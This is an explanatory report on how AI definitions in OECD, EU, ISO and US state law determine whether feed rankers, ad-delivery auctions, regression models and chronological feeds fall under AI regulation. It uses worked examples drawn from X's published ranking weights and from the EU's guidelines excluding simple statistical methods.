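# How legal definitions of AI decide which recommender and ranking systems are regulated

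## How ranking systems work and what a legal definition decides

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a social feed, products in a shop or search results. Most large ones use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to records of what people did and use it to predict what they will do next. During the 2020s, the European Union, South Korea and several US states passed laws on artificial intelligence. Whether one of these laws applies to a particular recommender system depends on how the law defines AI (or the term it uses instead) and on which uses it lists. A covered use is a listed use that triggers duties, such as hiring or credit scoring.

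Some software does not fit these laws well. Many social feeds use engagement-optimised ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, like, comment or share. This ranking uses some of the most advanced machine learning in commercial service, yet few legislators have listed it as a covered use. In advertising systems, the advertiser picks an audience and the platform's software picks which people in that audience see the ad. Banks have scored borrowers with simple statistics for decades, so a definition broad enough to cover a modern feed may also cover an old credit score.

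### Ranking a feed

X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest platform to study because it publishes its code. In the notes to a May release, X (2026) described the pipeline behind its "For You" feed. Two components first gather candidate posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches posts from other accounts by turning the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then fetching the posts whose numbers best match the user's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walkthrough of the code, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

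Next, a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's recent likes, replies and other actions. For every candidate post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of a range of actions. X's May notes list fifteen, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post; the later version that JOPR examined has about sixty. The network handles each post separately, so a post's probabilities do not depend on which other posts are in the pool.

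The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results,

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

and sorts the posts by score. According to JOPR, X keeps the top fifty and shows 35. The spare fifteen cover for posts that a separate safety check removes after the sorting.

To see how the weights affect ranking, suppose a feed counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and comments, with a weight of 15. A user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of commenting on it. The same user has a 25% chance of liking post B and a 0.5% chance of commenting on it.

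- Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.40
- Post B: 1 × 0.25 + 15 × 0.005 = 0.325

Post A ranks above post B, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like post B. Someone decided that a comment is worth fifteen likes, but nobody at the platform made a decision about either post.

On 13 August 2026 X added its production weights to the public code. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a company statement that the aim was to let people judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a news report on a Russian security site, gives the main figures. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a new follow 4, a reply 5, and a share by copied link 20. The negative weights are larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234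 for a report.

Under X's weights for likes and replies, posts A and B both score 0.15, so less common actions decide their order. If the model predicts a 0.01% chance that the user will report post A, that post's score drops by 0.0234 and post B ranks first.

The weights in X's code multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Many readers of the code misunderstood this, divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment the next day to correct this. Antipov explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be huge to affect the score at all.

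After adding up a post's score, the system adjusts it. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep only 75% of their score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. One post from a little-known account can move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to give it some exposure. X said in its May notes that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may well be a fair account of the network's inputs, but how the system uses the network's output still depends on constants that X's staff write into a file. The feed therefore runs on both learned predictions and human rules.

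The weights also change over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about an earlier release in 2023, noted that the company had already changed its published weights once. In late 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who follows every release, reported a like weight of 0.708 and a "not interested" weight that had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in five steps or fewer. With the new like weight and the reply weight still at 5, post B in the example beats post A by 0.202 to 0.171, so changing one weight breaks the earlier tie without retraining the network. A risk assessment of such a feed therefore describes the feed on one particular day, unless someone keeps the assessment up to date.

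### Delivering an ad

Advertising adds money to the same machinery. The advertiser does the targeting: it chooses an audience, say adults within thirty miles of Leeds. The platform then does the delivery, which means choosing who in that audience sees the ad. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, holds an instant auction whenever a user opens one of its apps, billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the rule for Facebook as

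$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality}$$

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking or buying, and the quality term stands for how relevant and well made the ad is. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar mix of bids, campaign goals and a quality score. Companies word the formula differently, but a prediction about the individual user sits in the middle of it.

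Suppose a recruitment agency bids $10 for each job application, and its ad has a quality value of $0.01. Ana and Ben are both in the audience it chose. The platform's model gives Ana a 3% chance of applying and Ben a 1% chance. A shoe shop is competing for the same slot with an ad worth $0.22 for either of them. (All of these figures are invented.)

- Ana: 10 × 0.03 + 0.01 = $0.31, so she sees the job.
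- Ben: 10 × 0.01 + 0.01 = $0.11, so he sees the shoes.

The agency never asked the platform to leave Ben out. It would have to bid more than $21 per application to reach him, and it has no way of knowing that. The difference between targeting and delivery matters legally because a rule about the advertiser's choices does not cover what happened to Ben.

Feeds and ads are also not fully separate. JOPR found that on X, the software that inserts ads can move ordinary posts after ranking has finished, to keep ads from appearing beside unsuitable content.

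### Logistic regression

Both kinds of system need a way to turn facts about a person into a probability, and neural networks are a fairly recent way of doing it. Logistic regression is much older. Statisticians have used it since the middle of the twentieth century, and lenders still rely on it. It gives each input a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

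$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

The $x$ values are the inputs, the $b$ values are the weights, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%. The probability approaches 100% as the total rises and 0% as it falls.

A fitting procedure, not a person, sets the $b$ values. It finds the values that make the known outcomes of past cases most probable. For a lender, the cases are old loans, the inputs might be income and missed payments, and the outcome is whether the borrower defaulted. For a feed, the cases are posts and the outcome is whether people liked them.

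A feed's regression might have three inputs: whether the user follows the author (1 or 0), how many of the author's posts the user has liked before, and the post's age in hours. Suppose fitting gives a starting value of −3 and weights of 1, 0.2 and −0.1. If the user follows the author and has liked five of their posts, the total for a ten-hour-old post is −3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = −2, which converts to a 12% chance of a like. If the post were two hours old, the total would be −1.2 and the chance 23%.

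Anyone can see how this model uses age, because each extra hour lowers the total by 0.1 and age has no other effect. A transformer can't be read this way, since it computes its own intermediate quantities from the raw history, through many layers, before it produces an answer. But a network that predicts a like usually ends with the same squeezing function, and its parameters come from past data in the same general way. The long dispute over whether regression counts as AI is about these similarities and differences.

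### Four systems to hold against a law

Statutes are easier to compare with fixed examples. The four below differ in the respects that legal definitions tend to turn on.

Like X's "For You" feed, the neural feed ranker uses a neural network to predict the probabilities of many actions, combines them in a weighted sum and sorts posts by the result. The ad delivery system runs the auction that Ana and Ben went through. The regression feed ranker does the same job as the neural one, with the same weights on likes and comments, but gets each probability from a logistic regression. The newest-first feed takes the posts of the accounts a user follows and sorts them by time. X still had a feed of this type in 2023, as a tab beside the ranked one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of the X users surveyed that summer were using it.

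| System | What software learns from data | What people write |
|---|---|---|
| Neural feed ranker | The network's parameters | Action weights, filters, discounts |
| Ad delivery system | The estimated action rates | The auction formula, the bid, the target audience |
| Regression feed ranker | One small set of weights per predicted action | The choice of inputs, action weights, filters |
| Newest-first feed | Nothing | The whole rule |

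If the regression gives the same probabilities as the network (10% and 2% for post A, 25% and 0.5% for post B), the two rankers produce the same feed. A definition that covers only one of them therefore distinguishes them by method, even though users see the same result. The newest-first feed predicts nothing, but it still chooses and orders what people see, so it is a recommender system in the ordinary sense.

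In real products, a single feed can contain several models of different kinds. X's older public code, for example, has a "light ranker" inside its search index and a neural "heavy ranker" for the later stage. A newest-first feed often has a learned spam filter in front of it, but the newest-first feed in the table does not, so it is a clear example of software with no learned part.

### The definition and the covered use

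An AI law's main duties usually apply to a system only if it meets the law's definition and is put to a covered use. The OECD and EU definitions center on inference, meaning that the system works out from its inputs how to produce an output, rather than following rules written entirely by people. California's privacy rules instead define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making.

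Laws also differ in the uses they cover. The EU AI Act applies its main safety requirements only to high-risk AI systems. A stand-alone system is generally high-risk if its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies for it, is listed in the Act's Annex III. In the United States, state laws more often refer to consequential decisions, which have a major effect on a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit or health care.

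A statute might define AI as software that learns from data and regulate its use in hiring and lending. The newest-first feed would not meet that definition. The neural ranker and the regression ranker would, but the statute still wouldn't cover them because ordering posts is neither hiring nor lending. The ad delivery system is less clear. When it shows a job ad to Ana and a shoe ad to Ben, it affects who hears about a vacancy, and lawyers could argue over whether that is a use in hiring. If the statute widened its definition to "any computation that ranks people or content", all four systems would meet it, but the feeds would have no new obligations because the list of covered uses would be the same. If it instead kept the narrow definition and added "ordering content on large social platforms" to the list, it would cover both learned rankers but not the newest-first feed.

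A company can avoid the duties by showing either that its software is not AI under the law in question or that nobody uses it for any of the listed purposes.

A system that meets both conditions is subject to a fairly standard set of duties, which drafters mostly designed with hiring or lending in mind. Some fit feeds better than others. A risk assessment requires the company to look for foreseeable harms before release and again after major changes, and for a feed someone has to decide whether changing the weight on likes is a major change. Documentation is more straightforward. The company records the training data, the purpose, the tests and, for a ranker, the action weights. Human oversight is the hardest to apply. A loan officer can look at one score and overrule it, but no employee can review a feed that software assembles for each user at each visit, so oversight of a ranker would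 have to mean the power to change its weights or switch it off. Notice means telling people that an automated system is in use and perhaps what its main factors are. An opt-out gives a loan applicant a human reviewer, but for a social media user it most naturally means a newest-first feed.

### Why people want feeds regulated

Critics argue that ranking by predicted engagement favours sensational and hostile posts, which draw reactions, and that this harms politics. Experiments on real users partly support this. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or rearranged them by one of five methods, such as moving up posts that bridge political divides. The study ran for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the five methods narrowed the gap between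 people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the gap had been growing by only about 0.6 degrees a year. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 and users reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms made the change themselves.

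Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its ranked feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the newest-first feed to the ranked one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. X has since replaced the ranking model, so the direction of the shift may not hold for today's feed. Switching in either direction did not change hostility between the parties. Switching users from the ranked feed to the newest-first one had no significant effect on their political views. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. A law that gives users an opt-out after years of ranked feeds may therefore undo little of their effect.

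## The case for a broad definition of AI

A neural feed ranker and a regression feed ranker can produce identical feeds, so people who favour a broad definition of AI argue that the law should treat the two alike. They want legislators to define AI broadly, without naming any technique, and to let a short list of risky uses decide who has duties. A company could not then avoid these duties by changing its method, because its software would still meet the definition and do the same job.

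Texas nearly left the kind of gap that supporters of a broad definition worry about. The bill that became the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* originally defined AI by technique, as machine learning and similar technologies that train statistical models on data. A lender could have stayed outside that definition by using an expert system, a program that reasons from facts and rules written down by specialists. The definition that passed in 2025 borrows its wording from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and covers expert systems too.

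The same gap can appear over time. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post explaining the organisation's definition, points out that much of the public no longer thinks of optical character recognition (software that reads printed text) as AI, although it uses textbook AI methods. A law that defined AI by what seems impressive would stop covering systems as people got used to them.

The last argument is that laws should define AI consistently, and California's legislators have pressed it hardest. By April 2024, their 2023–2024 session had produced 63 bills and resolutions containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", up from 13 in the previous session, and many had their own definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis of a bill to standardize the definition, proposes starting with a single broad one. Each later bill could then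 add language to narrow its own scope.

### The OECD wording, element by element

OECD members agreed on a definition of an "AI system" in May 2019, as part of the organization's AI principles, and revised it in November 2023. They defined a system rather than AI itself because a system is easier for policymakers to act on. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, part of a catalogue of AI definitions, lists the 2019 wording as one of the sources of later definitions.

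| Element | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of thing | "machine-based system" | unchanged |
| Aim | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What it does | "can … make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same with "content" added, after "such as" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
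| Second sentence | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because a system can pursue an aim that nobody wrote into it. A self-driving car that obeys traffic rules contains no instruction to protect lives, and a chatbot acquires much of its aim by imitating human text. The later post adds a class of objectives that are "not fully known in advance", such as those of a recommender system that uses feedback to narrow down what each user prefers. The objective of X's feed is more explicit, because it is a weighted sum that anyone can read in the code.

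The most important change, made in 2023, is that a system must infer how to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The 2019 text required only that it "make" them. The OECD explains that a system infers when it computes an output by passing its input through one or more models. Its example is an image-classifying neural network, which it describes as "a parameterised algebraic expression" made up of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear operations. The explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024), published that March, also applies the term to the building phase, when developers derive a model from data.

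The OECD's other edits are smaller. Adding "content" makes clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images, though it regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real.

The OECD's post ties adaptiveness to a system that continues to evolve its model after release. The OECD's first example is a recommender that adapts to individual preferences, which can mislead because a feed can adapt to a user without any change to the model. X's ranking network takes a user's recent likes as input, so the feed changes when the user's habits do, even if every parameter in the network stays the same. Editing the weight on likes isn't adaptiveness either, because X's staff make that change.

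As the OECD notes, a safety test at release may no longer hold once a system has adapted, so a regulator would need assurance about every version the system might turn into. But adaptiveness does not decide whether something is an AI system, because the second sentence of the OECD definition only describes it as one way such systems differ.

### How the EU's wording differs

The EU AI Act uses the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word. The Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has the same phrases on objectives, inference, outputs and environments. The difference is that EU legislators folded the OECD's second sentence into the first. Under the Act, an AI system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so autonomy looks like a condition and adaptiveness is optional. The phrase about operating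 with varying levels comes from the OECD's 2019 version. The OECD had cut it because readers might think it meant one system whose autonomy rises and falls.

A system needs only "some degree of independence" from human involvement to count as autonomous, according to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, which reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that explains the definition. Any feed assembled automatically, without an employee's approval, meets that requirement, including one that shows the newest items first.

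Recital 12 narrows the definition more than any word in Article 3(1). It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and it treats inference as more than "basic data processing". The OECD's definition has no such exclusion, and its post describes the definition as including simple systems. Recitals guide interpretation and do not bind as articles do, but a court interpreting "infers" would almost certainly start with Recital 12.

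The recital also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, and the European Commission (2025) confirmed this in its published answers to questions on the Act. People write the rules of an expert system too, so the two passages need reconciling. The OECD's account of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, suggests how to do so. Engineers gave the machine the rules of chess, which allowed it to make legal moves but not to pick good ones, so it found good moves by working through possible continuations. On this reading, human-written rules exclude a program from the definition when they already fix the output, but not when the program has to reason from them to an answer. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), authorities should judge each system on its own characteristics.

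The recital distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. For example, the objective of a feed's ranker might be to maximise a weighted sum of likes and replies, while the provider's documents might give its purpose as showing people posts they will find interesting. The objective helps determine whether the software is AI, and the purpose helps determine its risk class under Annex III.

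EU legislators could have changed this in 2026, when they amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows Article 3(1) unchanged.

### Other definitions in the same family

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, is broader. The Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) reissued it in July, and it still defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs" for "human-defined objectives", without mentioning inference. A note adds that the system "can use various techniques and approaches" to develop a model, which permits a model without requiring one.

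US federal law keeps the OECD's 2019 wording and adds to it. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 9401. Definitions* (2024) applies to a chapter on national AI research and coordination, so it regulates no one directly. Under its second sentence, which a Saint Louis University library guide gives in full, AI systems perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models to formulate options. A lawyer could argue over whether a feed "perceives" anything when it reads a log of clicks. The second step applies more clearly, because it describes model fitting fairly exactly.

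California's AB 2885, in force since January 2025, follows the 2023 text but leaves out the examples of outputs and the reference to adaptiveness. It covers an "engineered or machine-based system", and the committee's staff supported the word "engineered" because future AI might run on biological tissue. They gave social media platforms' content recommendation systems as an example of influence on a virtual environment. Texas's definition covers "any machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs and does not mention autonomy or adaptiveness. Texas also requires courts to construe the statute broadly.

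Colorado used nearly the same sentence as Texas in its 2024 AI Act but has since dropped it. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a shift from "artificial intelligence" to "automated decision-making technology".

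### The four test systems under the OECD wording

The neural feed ranker meets every element of the definition. It has an explicit objective (the weighted sum), takes a user's history as input, and produces predictions and then an ordering that shapes a virtual environment. The deciding word is "infers". The ranker infers both when training derives the network from data and when the network processes the user's history on each visit.

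Whether a definition of AI covers the ad delivery system depends on the words "system" and "decisions". The auction formula is arithmetic that people wrote, so a platform might argue that only the model that produces the estimated action rate is AI and that the auction is ordinary software. The OECD treats a model as one component of an AI system, which makes that distinction hard to defend. When the auction shows Ben an ad for shoes instead of a job, the whole system produces that decision, and a learned prediction makes the difference.

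A feed ranker that uses regression also meets the OECD's definition because it "infers". The OECD's description of a neural network fits a logistic regression just as well, and the fitting procedure derives the model from data. The OECD's wording sets no minimum size or complexity. The dispute over whether the EU's version sets one centers on recital 12.

A newest-first feed is hard to classify under the OECD definition. It runs on a machine, has an objective (recent posts first), takes input and produces an order that influences what people see. Only the word "infers" can exclude it. The better reading is that the feed has no model, because it only compares times and its rule already determines the order, whereas the rules of chess don't determine which move to make. But some of the OECD's explanations support including the feed, since they say that input can include rules, people can build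 models by hand, and an objective can be implicit in a rule. The OECD also concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software.

The newest-first feed is also the best test of the other definitions, because the three learned systems meet all of them, except possibly regression in the EU, where there is a strong argument that it qualifies.

| Definition | Words that could exclude the newest-first feed | Result |
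|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | None | Covered, if ordering posts is recommending |
| OECD, 2023 | "infers" | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | "infers", with recital 12 | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | None | Covered, on the same condition as OECD 2019 |
| US federal | "abstract … into models" | Probably not covered |
| California | "infer" | Probably not covered |
| Texas | "infers" | Probably not covered |

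The 2023 revision, usually described as extending the definition to generative AI, also made it possible to exclude simple software.

### The objection about ordinary software

Critics say that a definition this broad covers software nobody thinks of as AI. A shopkeeper who uses a spreadsheet to draw a trend line through last year's sales has derived a model from data and used it to make a prediction. Spam filters and spell-checkers often learn from examples too. Colorado's legislators wrote exceptions to address this problem. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the new law's definition excludes spam filtering, spell-checking, databases and spreadsheets, among other things.

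Legal uncertainty burdens even firms that turn out to be exempt. *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, by the law firm CMS, calls "AI system" probably the most important term in the regulation because it determines who has obligations at all. It also describes a conflict between flexible wording and legal certainty. California's committee had the same difficulty. Its staff wrote that AI "is not fundamentally different from other computer functions" and, a page later in the same document, that inference "fundamentally separates" the two.

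Supporters reply that a definition alone imposes no duties. AB 2885 is good evidence for this. Nobody had registered support or opposition when the committee heard the bill, which is hard to imagine if it had imposed costs on every company that uses a spreadsheet. In another California statute, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*, the same broad definition of AI comes first, but a "covered provider" must produce a generative system, one that creates synthetic text, images, video or audio, with more than a million monthly users. The shopkeeper's trend line is AI under that section but is subject to no duties. The same is true of the neural feed ranker, which has enough users but does not generate content.

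### Duties on every AI system

The reply is weaker where a law attaches consequences to a system simply because it is AI. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, does this. It concerns the skills to use AI in an informed way, and since February 2025 it has applied to every provider and deployer, whatever the system's risk class. It originally required them to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient literacy. Under the Digital Omnibus, they need only take measures that support literacy and do not have to guarantee any individual a particular level. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July.

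A firm that forecasts its stock with a regression may well be subject to this duty. The article takes account of context and staff experience, so a short briefing would presumably be enough. The reply holds here only because the duty is so light. Under the same definition, a requirement to test and document every AI system would also apply to the shopkeeper.

California has a rule that covers AI in any use and burdens ordinary software even less. AB 316, which AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) records as enacted, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, names the Organization for Social Media Safety as one of the bill's two sponsors, and the group said it expected "Big Social" to blame its own systems in court. Under the broad definition,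 a platform cannot recover that defence by replacing a neural ranker with a regression. The shopkeeper loses nothing, since no court would accept the defence for a trend line.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, objected that courts might also shut out relevant evidence on causation or on other parties' fault. The committee's staff answered that the bill removes one defence and leaves defendants free to bring such evidence.

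The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act apply to any AI system, and two of them could in principle reach feeds and advertising. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system aims to materially distort people's behaviour or has that effect, and if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Ranking posts by predicted likes would seldom fall under the first ban, because nothing in it is purposefully deceptive. It is easier to imagine the second ban applying. If people in debt are the most likely to click on loan advertisements, a system that ranks advertisements by estimated action rate will show them more of those advertisements without anyone at the platform choosing to.

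The reply holds for the shopkeeper, because Article 5 bans harmful conduct and drawing a trend line involves none of it. But Article 5 weakens the claim that nobody can escape by changing method. Suppose the platform replaced its learned predictions with a staff-written rule that sends loan advertisements to poor postcodes. The harm could be just as bad, but recital 12 would take the rule outside the definition and so outside the ban, leaving other laws to deal with it. A broad definition stops platforms from avoiding the ban by switching from one learned method to another, but not by switching to rules written entirely by people. Few large platforms would give up accurate predictions to do that.

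Texas's bans on certain uses of AI apply to everyone, but they depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A feed that promotes videos about self-harm because people watch them to the end would probably fall outside the ban, since its operator aimed to increase viewing time. Ben would also have trouble, because unequal results alone don't prove intent. If the ad delivery system showed a job mostly to one sex, a regulator would still need evidence of what the platform meant to do. Older credit scoring is even less exposed to the discrimination ban, because a federally insured bank that follows banking law counts as complying with it.

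The Texas definition determines which systems the attorney general can investigate without first proving intent. After a consumer complains of a violation, the attorney general may demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance metrics and known limitations. The operator of the regression feed ranker would have to explain its model, while the operator of the newest-first feed could answer that it has no AI system to describe. A company that violates the Act has 60 days to fix the violation before the state can sue, and penalties for a violation that cannot be fixed run from $80,000 to $200,000.

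## The case for leaving older statistical methods out

Banks and insurers want EU law to exempt regression and closely related methods, even when these do the same job as a neural network. They argue that people can interpret these models, that the models stay fixed after fitting, and that financial supervisors already check them.

The dispute concerns generalised linear models (GLMs), a family that includes linear and logistic regression. A GLM adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed function. Generalised additive models (GAMs) do the same but apply a smooth curve to each input instead of a single weight.

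The European Central Bank (2026) argued in an opinion of 13 March that a small and stable set of parameters fully explains what a generalised linear model (GLM) does, and that standard statistical tools show how much each parameter matters. In the bank's view, the AI Act's heavier duties are meant for "black-box" systems, so imposing them on GLMs would add cost and barely reduce risk.

A worked example in the German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) makes the point about readability well. It predicts the number of claims on a motor insurance policy:

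$$\mu = e^{-3.50 \,-\, 0.025 \times \text{age} \,+\, 0.000045 \times \text{mileage} \,+\, 0.18 \times \text{region} \,+\, 0.14 \times \text{car type}}$$

For a 40-year-old with an annual mileage of 12,000, in region class 3, with a car in type class 4, the exponent is −2.86, so the model predicts 0.057 claims. For a 50-year-old who is otherwise identical, it predicts 0.045. Ten more years of age cut the prediction by 22% whatever the other inputs, and an auditor can check that on paper. The actuaries also fitted a neural network to the same invented data, and its predictions were irregular in places.

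The actuaries add that the equation does not change between updates. At each update, people choose the new data, re-estimate the model, validate it and approve it, under EU solvency rules, the German regulator BaFin and the profession's own standards. The actuaries also predict that if a readable model brings the same paperwork as an opaque one, insurers will have less reason to choose the readable one. This is their best argument, because the people the Act is meant to protect would lose out.

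The point about fixed models is weaker. A neural network's parameters can also stay fixed between releases, so many networks would pass the same test. The argument from readability has limits too. A feed ranker that uses logistic regression can have a separate weight for each of ten million authors, which is too many for anyone to read. Even when a lender's staff can see exactly how far a postcode lowers a score, the applicant may see nothing.

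### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's first draft, proposed in April 2021, clearly covered older statistical methods. It defined AI as software that used at least one technique from an annex and generated outputs for objectives set by people. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and a third group that included "statistical approaches" and Bayesian estimation, so logistic regression counted as AI on any reading.

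European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that both of the EU's lawmaking bodies then changed the text. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022. It wanted clearer criteria for telling AI apart from simpler software, so it deleted the annex, including the group of statistical methods. It also required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to reach its objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These changes narrowed the definition less than they seemed to, because a recital in the Council's text still gave logistic regression as an example of a machine-learning method.

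Parliament's position of June 2023 named no techniques. It followed the OECD's definition closely and covered any machine-based system with some autonomy that could generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on the OECD's newly revised wording, which includes "infers". None of these drafts exempted regression by name.

*Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the banks had sought an exclusion since negotiations began, and that the Commission had recently told member states' representatives that it considered these techniques to be AI. Two months later, on 6 February 2025, the Commission published its guidelines on the definition. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the guidelines excluded systems based on logistic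 regression, "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks". The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025.

### The four groups the Commission excluded

The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that some software infers "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition because it has little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust its output. The Commission describes four groups of such software.

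| Group | Examples | Why the Commission leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | Learned shortcuts in weather simulation; allocating satellite bandwidth | They speed up an established calculation |
| Basic data processing | Database sorting and filtering, spreadsheets, sales dashboards | People wrote all the instructions, and nothing learns at any stage |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches moves using a hand-written evaluation | It applies rules of thumb and does not learn from data |
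| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule achieves the same performance |

A newest-first feed is a form of database sorting, so it is not AI under the EU definition. The chess program is harder to classify because the OECD regards Deep Blue as AI, and the Commission itself counts search methods as AI techniques a few pages earlier. Lawyers at Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, found no obvious logic behind the examples. As far as they could tell, the definition excludes "basic" rules and includes complex ones, regardless of who wrote them.

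Paragraph 49, on simple prediction, excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. This test is unusual because it depends on how well the software performs, regardless of how it works. The Commission's examples are all averages or something close to them, including a shop's forecast of daily sales. A shopkeeper who forecasts sales with a trend line therefore has a fair claim to be entirely outside the Act, and so free of the AI literacy duty.

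Paragraph 37 lists personalised content recommendations in search engines as a use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from feedback. Paragraph 57 contrasts AI-based recommenders, which draw on large-scale data, adapt to users in real time and personalise heavily, with older ones that rely on "static, rule-based mechanisms and limited data". The neural feed ranker clearly belongs to the AI-based group, and so does the regression feed ranker, which learns from the same logs and personalises in the same way. Unless another paragraph excludes it, the regression ranker is an AI system.

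### Fitting both rankers to the same clicks

Suppose a platform has a log of 4,000 post views and wants to predict clicks from two facts: whether the user follows the author, and whether the post is a video. There are 1,000 views of each combination. (The numbers are invented.)

| Post | Actual clicks | Regression predicts | Neural network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Followed author only | 300 | 250 | 300 |
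| Video only | 300 | 250 | 300 |
| Both | 450 | 500 | 450 |

The regression has a starting value and one weight for each of the two facts the engineers chose. A fitting procedure, rather than a person, sets these three numbers. If all three begin at zero, the model gives every view a 50% chance of a click and expects 2,000 clicks, when there were 1,100. The procedure adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the expected clicks match the real ones in total (1,100), on posts by followed authors (750) and on videos (750). It ends with a starting value of −2.2 and a weight of 1.1 for each fact.

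The network is fitted with the same aim. Because it can compute intermediate quantities, it also learns that the two facts together add less than the sum of their separate effects, and it matches all four rows. An analyst who noticed this could give the regression a third input for posts with both properties. After refitting, that input would have a weight of about −1.45 and the regression would match the network exactly. In this example, the methods differ in whether a person or the fitting procedure has to find the pattern.

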